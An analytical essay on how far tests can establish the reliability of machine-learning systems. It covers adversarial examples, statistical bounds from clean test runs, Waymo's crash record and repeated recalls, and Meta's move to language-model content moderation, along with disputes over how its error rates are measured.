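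Engineers can add a category for everything else, but they can only fill it with examples they have thought of. They can also compare the network's internal calculations for a new input with those for its training examples, and send the input to a person if the match is poor. This can catch unfamiliar inputs, but it also rejects some that the network had classified correctly.

Training a model on a wider range of images doesn't guarantee that it will flag images it can't interpret. In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested three general models on luggage x-rays. In the two published examples, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to identify a blade and a 3D-printed gun, while LLaVA-NeXT mistook the images for medical scans. Two examples can't establish an error rate, and those models are now old. But none of the three is reported to have responded that it couldn't read this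 kind of image, which would have been the most useful answer.

### The same mistake in every copy

Two officers who each miss 5% of dangerous bags will both miss only 0.25% of them if their mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of the same software with that miss rate will still miss 5% together, because they give the same output for the same image. A bag that gets past the software at one airport will probably get past it at every airport with the same version and similar scanners.

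Buying software from different companies may help less than it seems. Yang and colleagues tested 12 models that had not been used to choose the questions. On the 124 original images, they scored between 15.3% and 37.9%, although they got at least 64% of ordinary questions right. If the images had merely been hard, the models should have scored about 40.7%, the rate expected from random guessing. Their lower scores suggest that many of them tended to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

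One advantage of identical copies is that engineers can repair them all at once. Teaching a lesson to thousands of human drivers could take years, whereas a company can send a corrected rule overnight to every car it runs, although a bad update would spread just as quickly.

### Misleading inputs and patterns people cannot see

People can also design inputs to mislead a classifier. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other researchers have misled systems that recognise road signs and faces. Ordinary test sets contain no such inputs, so a high score is not evidence that a classifier can resist them. By about 2019, some defences had worked for a while and then failed, and training networks on misleading examples often made them less accurate on normal images.

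In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of these mistakes may have a better explanation than that the network has learned nonsense. Buckner starts from the surprising fact that an input made to mislead one network often misleads others, which even give it the same wrong label. This would be hard to explain if each network had only memorised random quirks of its own training set.

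Buckner draws on experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on misleading images. The networks could still classify new, ordinary images well. Training networks on images without the subtle features that people can't recognise made them harder to mislead but also less accurate, so those features must have carried real information about the labels. Buckner compares the features to colours that birds see in one another's feathers, which are real even though people can't see them.

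But Buckner doesn't conclude that the networks are right, because a feature can help with prediction and still be an artifact, a by-product of the method used to observe something. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was coming from, but the flare is produced by the camera's lens. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine as he cycled through. The migraine was an accurate sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though his own visual system produced it.

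Suppose a luggage classifier relies on a faint texture that officers can't see. The texture might come from the explosive, or from the way one make of scanner builds its images. Either way, it would raise the test score, but if it comes from the scanner, the classifier could start missing bombs when the airport buys a different make.

Buckner suggests working out which design choices produce which artifacts, and checking whether differently built networks find the same feature. He also suggests testing whether changing the feature changes the object itself, since changing an artifact would not. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence if they all trained on images from the same scanner. His argument is more helpful for science than for content moderation, because people can't appeal a decision based on a pattern that no human can perceive.

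### What a clean test proves

None of this makes testing useless, but it limits what a test can prove, even one with no failures at all. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

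Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how reliable the system seemed before the test.

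If a scanner detects 59 test items in a row, the result supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. A scanner with a rate of exactly 95% would detect all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). To support a rate of 99%, the scanner must detect 299 in a row. If the tester plans to allow one miss, supporting a 95% rate takes 93 items instead of 59.

A scanner that detects 98% of items has only about a 30% chance of detecting all 59 in the test, so it will usually fail, even though the test is designed to show only 95% detection. Its maker will then be tempted to try again. But a scanner that detects exactly 95% of items would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the scanner needed.

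The result also applies only to items like those tested. If all 59 were blocks of explosive with wires attached, the test doesn't measure how well the classifier detects thin sheets without wires. And if the tester scanned one block 59 times in the same suitcase, the trials weren't independent and might provide little more evidence than a single trial.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

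One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were better than human drivers would take many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving an improvement at the same level of confidence.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be evidence that a car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. This evidence is faster to gather, but a car that is good at avoiding minor collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people. A short road test provides even less evidence of safety. RAND has said in testimony that such a test can show basic driving skills but not how safely a car will perform.

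A modern company could run far more than 100 cars. With 3,000 at the same pace, it would reach 275 million miles in about five months. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, and companies keep changing their software. If the company replaced its software every month and counted only the miles driven by the latest version, each version would cover about 55 million miles. A month without a death would then give an upper bound of about 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

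Most updates probably change very little, so discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict. But an update that fixes one problem can create another, so the company shouldn't automatically count them all. It has to explain why the old evidence still applies, because the mileage alone doesn't show that.

A new operating domain causes the same difficulty. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, the company would have 2.75 million snowy miles without a death. The upper bound on the death rate in snow would be about 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the overall human rate, so the company couldn't use this record to show that its cars drive well in snow, even if they do.

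### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a luggage scanner, engineers might claim that the software detects thin sheets of explosive at a stated rate, cite a test with 299 sheets, and explain why those sheets resemble what a smuggler would pack. They would also list their assumptions, such as the make of scanner, so that when the airport replaces the scanner, they can see which parts of the argument no longer hold.

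Classifiers make these arguments harder to write. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, including engineers from Airbus, Renault and Thales, point out that data largely determine what a trained model does, whereas ordinary software follows instructions. A reviewer can compare an instruction with a written requirement, but it is much harder to judge whether a million street photographs represent everything a car will meet, or even to define exactly what counts as a pedestrian.

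A safety case might have helped before the Tempe crash, because somebody at Uber would have had to look for evidence that the car could predict the path of a person crossing the road at any point. But a safety case can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. An outside reviewer can challenge a weak argument more easily than they can notice that one is missing.

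Staged release limits the harm from dangers the safety case left out. A company can begin with a few cars on easy roads, or have software score posts without acting on them, and expand only if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars, with regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. They wanted developers, insurers, the government and consumers to share liability during the pilots.

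A small pilot will probably miss rare faults. Suppose a fault causes a crash once every 10 million miles on average. A pilot of one million miles has about a 90% chance of ending without one. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one, and by then the cars may be in several cities. The pilot can still reveal common faults early, and near misses may expose some rare ones.

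Engineers can keep looking for failures after release. They can monitor the inputs for changes, such as new slang or a different mix of luggage, without knowing the correct label for each case. But to find out whether the classifier is still accurate, somebody has to check its decisions. Checking flagged cases is fairly easy because people already review them, but it won't reveal the cases the classifier should have flagged and didn't.

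Random checks of unflagged cases help only when misses are common. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 cases, the classifier left 989,060 unflagged, including 50 harmful ones. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of the unflagged cases at random would have about a 95% chance of finding no misses. That result would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of unflagged cases that are harmful, or almost 3,000 misses, more than the total number of harmful cases in the example. An airport can learn more by secretly putting test items into bags, but only about the kinds of item it has thought to include.

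## Driving: a good crash record with recurring faults

Failures are easier to find on the road than among unflagged posts or bags, because a crash usually leaves damage and a report. Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, publishes enough crash data for outsiders to compare its cars with human drivers, and the comparison strongly favours Waymo. But its cars have kept making a few kinds of mistake after the company repaired the software. In November 2026 California banned the cars from its freeways.

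### The record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For every million miles, they had 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 0.21. The table gives the main rates as numbers of crashes.

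| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |

(The first three rows are approximate. They follow from the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided and the percentage reduction.)

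These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Their advantage was smaller in rear-end crashes, where they had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by even more than injury crashes overall. So on Waymo's numbers, the software does not protect people inside the car by endangering people outside it, as some worry it might, or protect those outside by endangering those inside.

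The count of three serious crashes could be low partly by chance. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction might be nearer 85% than 95%. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Even so, the interval's upper limit of 8.8 is well below the comparison figure of 58.

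The record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways.

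It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were one crash per 200 miles. US police reports average about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so this choice makes a big difference, and Waymo seems to have made the right one.

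The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for them. Waymo's own count needs no such correction because federal rules require the company to report even minor crashes.

Most of the benefit remains without this correction. The human rate drops from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

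Location has a larger effect. If people in a city have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, the citywide average is three. A taxi company that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five, because more of its driving is on dangerous streets. Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way.

The human injury rate used as the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the benchmarks are so different. A challenge to the headline figure should probably start with those benchmarks.

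Waymo can't fully adjust its comparison with human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage estimates are annual averages, so it can't match its cars with human drivers hour by hour. None of its five cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, since nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

The count also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, Waymo wouldn't include the crash in this comparison. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so the exclusion is fair, but the figures don't cover all the trouble a badly placed car can cause.

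### Who has checked the figures

Waymo bases its method on three papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Anonymous experts reviewed the papers before publication, but the research is Waymo's own, so in effect the company paid for it. The latest paper covers 56.7 million miles. About four fifths of the current record is newer than that paper, so the reviewers assessed the method but not most of the results.

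Waymo also mentions a study by the insurer Swiss Re, which compared claims against Waymo with claims against people driving the latest cars. This is a tougher test, because new cars tend to have better safety features. But Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, and Waymo lists it as still in peer review.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the most independent check, analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. It is also the most limited check, because it compares Waymo with its own past, and a falling rate could still be higher than human drivers'.

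Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash it counts and the miles its cars drove in each area. A university or a rival could use these to redo the whole calculation, though they would have to take the mileage on trust.

Other operators publish much less. The Los Angeles Times notes that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim their technology is safer than human drivers. Federal rules require them to report crashes, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praises Waymo's openness on its website and hopes other companies will follow.

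Raw crash counts are a poor substitute for crash rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Without each company's mileage, that may show little more than that Waymo has the most cars. A company with a few dozen cars and a terrible crash rate would add few crashes to the total.

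### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

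Austin's school district counted 20 such incidents between the start of the school year and 1 December, while Atlanta's counted six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In one Austin case, a car drove past the bus "while the student was still in the road", the district's lawyer wrote in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

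Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA. Its cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software still recognised school buses, but it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for one was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

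The feature had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that distance was no guide to a fault that appeared only after the update and affected children at a bus stop. Any mileage total that combines software versions has this problem.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed new software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, the company filed a recall of the 3,067 vehicles it had already repaired. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

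By mid-January 2026 the number of incidents in Austin had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January, then drove past it after a remote worker gave the wrong answer to a question about the bus's signals.

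This helps explain how violations can continue even when a repair works. Waymo had fixed one cause of its cars passing school buses, but the January incident seems to have had another. The company linked only 12 citations to the fault behind its recall, fewer than the Austin district had counted by then.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that period, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person records the violation.

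Human drivers break this rule too. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and people were driving all of them except the Waymo car, which had also been the first to stop. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. Without them, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task, or were worse only for a few months.

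### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

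In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better classifier helps with the first cause but not the second, where the car has recognised the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else.

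The new software was meant to address both, and to slow a car if it might already be in roadworks. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when eight cars failed to respond properly to closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the recall documents. On 5 November three cars drove into roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed area on 9 November.

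On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because their repeated entry into active roadworks made them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

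On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over cars driving into closed lanes. It covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Cars had entered freeway roadworks again after the measures taken in April, after the new software in June and after the limits of 6 November. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it announced the recall.

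Commercial pressure may have influenced how quickly Waymo returned to freeways. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban and pointed out that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, which account for much of its potential revenue. That incentive is a reason for someone outside the company to decide when the next repair is good enough, though it doesn't show that Waymo rushed the one in June.

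### Losing track of what the sensors detected

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, this one about hand signals. In May one of its cars had stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic. Vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit a vehicle that had been out of view. Its software had recognised the order to stop but hadn't kept to it while the officer was hidden.

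The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe involved a similar loss of information, with a much worse result. Uber's software detected the woman but discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its label for her, so it lost the information that she was crossing. Waymo's software had correctly interpreted the officer's order to wait, then lost it while it still applied. An accuracy score for single images wouldn't measure this kind of failure, because the error is in what the software keeps from one moment to the next.

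Waymo's other recurring faults also go beyond labelling objects. In the school bus recall the error was in prediction, and in the freeway recall it was partly in how the software ranked dangers. Tempe remains the clearest example of perception failing over several seconds, but a better pedestrian detector would not have prevented either of these faults. Waymo recalled its cars for another such fault in May 2026, because on faster roads they might detect deep floodwater and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

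### Why the average barely changes

The good record and the repeated faults are compatible, partly because they concern different roads. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets, so it provides no human standard for judging how the cars drive on freeways. The cars can be far safer than human drivers on the streets of San Francisco and still be unready for roadworks on Route 101.

The illegal passes of school buses happened on surface streets, though, so something else must explain them. A driver can break a safety rule many times before anyone gets hurt. Suppose each illegal pass has a one in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child. The 30 passes counted in Austin and Atlanta would then cause 0.03 serious injuries on average. Waymo's figures show three serious crashes against an expected 58, so another 0.03 would be too small to notice.

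The absence of collisions doesn't show that the passes were safe, either. Waymo says that none of the 12 citations it linked to the first recall involved a collision. If those were the only passes, and each carried the same risk, that record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision risk of up to 22% per pass. The real risk is surely much lower, but 12 passes are too few to show that.

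The average would look good even if these faults started to injure people. If they had caused ten more serious crashes, Waymo's total would have been 13, still 78% below the human benchmark. The company could have advertised that figure truthfully, and the families of the people injured could still have asked why it hadn't repaired a fault it knew about.

Waymo's measure also counts each crash once, classified by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that killed five road workers would count the same as one that seriously injured one person. The statistical method treats crashes as independent, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on a single day in May.

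Waymo says the crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It judges that through its safety case before it releases new software. But when CBS News asked about the school bus investigation in December 2025, a spokesperson replied with the company's overall record, including its large reduction in injury crashes. That record is a good argument against taking all driverless taxis off the road, but it didn't address the request from the Austin school district, which had asked only for a pause at certain hours.

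On surface streets in these five cities, the benchmark would have to be very wrong for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as the average human driver, and replacing them all with human drivers would probably injure more people. This is the best evidence for relying on a proven record, but the record doesn't justify every manoeuvre the cars make or their use on every new kind of road.

California's order fits this reading. It stopped freeway driving, where the problems occurred, but allowed driving to continue on surface streets, where Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. This matches the reliabilist's advice to limit a system to the conditions in which it has proved reliable.

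A serious objection to the ban is that it could increase deaths. Some passengers will now travel with a human driver instead, and without a human benchmark for freeways, nobody has shown that Waymo's cars injure more people there than human drivers would. But the people most at risk from a car in a closed lane are road workers, who gain nothing from a quicker trip to the airport and put out cones so that they don't have to rely on each driver's judgement. They have a strong claim not to be part of the test while Waymo works out why its cars keep driving through closed lanes.

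## Content moderation: disputed errors and who bears them

Everyone can agree that something went wrong when a car drives into closed lanes, but people who agree on every fact about a deleted post can still dispute whether deleting it was a mistake. A moderation system's error rate therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct, and the platform usually chooses the judges. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now giving much of its review work to language models. It claims that they make fewer mistakes than people do, but some of its employees call the change a mess.

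### One post, from score to appeal

Suppose a man posts a joke that contains a slur for his own ethnic group, and a classifier scores it at 0.85 for hate speech. If the platform deletes posts that score above 0.9 and limits the reach of those above 0.7, the joke stays up but few people see it. One of them reports it, a language model or a human reviewer reviews it, and the platform takes it down.

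In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to send him a statement of reasons for both the removal and the reduced reach. The statement must name the rule and the facts the platform relied on, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. All but the smallest platforms also file these statements, without personal details, in a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million of them from eight very large platforms. Software enforced the vast majority of the decisions, and the platforms mostly applied them across the whole EU, so a post that causes offence in one country usually disappears in all of them.

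The man has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. This rule doesn't cover the original deletion, which software can carry out alone. If he loses, he can go to an independent body certified under the DSA, such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), which takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. The platform has to engage with that body's decision but doesn't have to follow it.

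Complaining to Meta has been harder than this suggests. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain why they disagreed with a decision or to send evidence. The man in Marseille could have asked for a review but couldn't have written that the slur was for his own group, the one fact a reviewer needed. In late November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to fix this binding, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. Meta has four months to add a text box and room for three attachments. Punto Informatico's *DSA* adds that reporting illegal content will take at most two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

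### Who decides what the right answer was

Meta measures its mistakes by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. Its precision is the share they confirm as violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review the same post, with a third to break a tie.

A tie-break produces a label, but the disagreement is still there. Imagine that 60% of Meta's trained reviewers would remove the joke and 40% would keep it. Two reviewers and a tie-breaker give the same result as a majority vote of three, and three reviewers picked at random would vote to remove it with probability

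0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

About 35% of such panels would record the removal as a mistake and the rest as correct. Meta's statistics will show a single definite answer, whichever panel it draws.

Disagreement also puts a ceiling on accuracy. If two careful reviewers disagree about a share d of posts, a classifier can match both of them on all the others, but on each disputed post it can match only one. Its average agreement with the two can't exceed

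(1 − d) + d/2 = 1 − d/2

If two reviewers disagree on 20% of posts, a classifier's average agreement with them can't exceed 90%. A classifier that scores 97% against one reviewer's labels has learned both the rule and that reviewer's habits, and it will score lower against another reviewer's labels.

Simple mistakes by labellers can make a system look less accurate than it is. If 95% of removals are correct, and labellers misjudge 5% of the correct removals and 5% of the incorrect ones, they will confirm only 90.5% of all removals (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). So some of the moderation mistakes Meta reports may be labelling errors.

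Labels can also change while the posts stay the same. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work.

All of these figures measure only how accurately platforms apply their rules. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and made the rest to remove content reported as illegal. If Meta writes a bad rule and follows it perfectly, its precision will be 100%, so no accuracy test could settle a complaint that the rule itself is unfair.

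### What published error rates leave out

Meta published its first worldwide precision figures in December 2025. In the third quarter, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in every ten removals was wrong, and also that less than one in every 1,000 posts produced was wrongly removed. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second sounds much better because it includes the hundreds of billions of posts that Meta left alone, which is little comfort to people whose posts were wrongly removed.

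Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million false alarms on Facebook that quarter and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both. By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Precision does not measure how many harmful posts a platform misses, and a company can raise it simply by removing less. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, its precision is 90%. If it then raises its threshold and removes only 500, 40 of them wrongly, its precision rises to 92%, but 440 harmful posts that it used to catch now stay up. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* suggests that something like this may have happened after Meta relaxed enforcement in January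 2025, and points to a 20% drop in the bullying that Meta found before users reported it. That drop could also reflect a fall in bullying.

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. According to Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow the Commission's common template in full, and they give both precision and recall (the share of violations that the software finds). This is an improvement because the two figures together would reveal if a company had merely raised its threshold for flagging content, though recall remains hard to estimate when harms are rare.

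Companies may still mean different things by an error. TikTok says that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content it dealt with in the EU, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. At face value, TikTok's software makes about a quarter as many wrong removals as Meta's systems and reviewers. That comparison is reasonable if "confirmed" means that a second reviewer agreed, but if it means that nobody appealed successfully, wrong decisions that users gave up contesting are counted as correct.

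Outside tests of what moderation misses also rely on disputed labels. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, and in 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). Since the ADL chose and judged the items itself, the 7% removal rate partly measures how far its idea of hate differs from Meta's. That difference is less likely to explain the 20 unreviewed reports, because nobody at Meta had judged them.

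### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years", but only once the new systems had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said they could work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. The announcement gives no error rate for any of these languages, and a model that can process posts in Amharic may still judge them poorly.

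The change went faster than that timetable implied. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced roughly half of human review requests, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, though the company disputes that cost is the reason. The percentages refer to review tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff.

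Meta defends the change mainly by citing its latest tests, in which it says the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. If both figures are correct, this is a better result than changing a threshold could normally achieve.

But Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that Meta hasn't described how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody independent has verified the result. Meta also hasn't published the human error rate, so a 13% reduction could mean an error rate of 8.7% for the models against 10% for humans, or 0.87% against 1%. Meta says it compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers, but it hasn't said whether this figure comes from that comparison.

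Which model was tested may also matter. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. A result for one is little evidence of how the other performs.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from anonymous Meta employees. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI systems that misread context, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee kept trying to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Users whose posts disappeared had more trouble reaching anyone who could help, even when they knew someone at the company. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some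 staff thought opaque systems could also obscure who was behind a contentious decision.

Meta answered that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also repeated the 13% figure. The employees can see problems that a test might miss, but they mostly hear about cases that went wrong, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs to the software.

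Their account and Meta's statistic can both be true. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, and 80% of posts are in languages the model handles well. If the model's error rate is 8% on those posts and 11.5% on the rest, its average is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, even though it makes more mistakes than humans did on a fifth of posts. The total number of mistakes could also rise, because a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision will make more overall once it makes about 15% more decisions.

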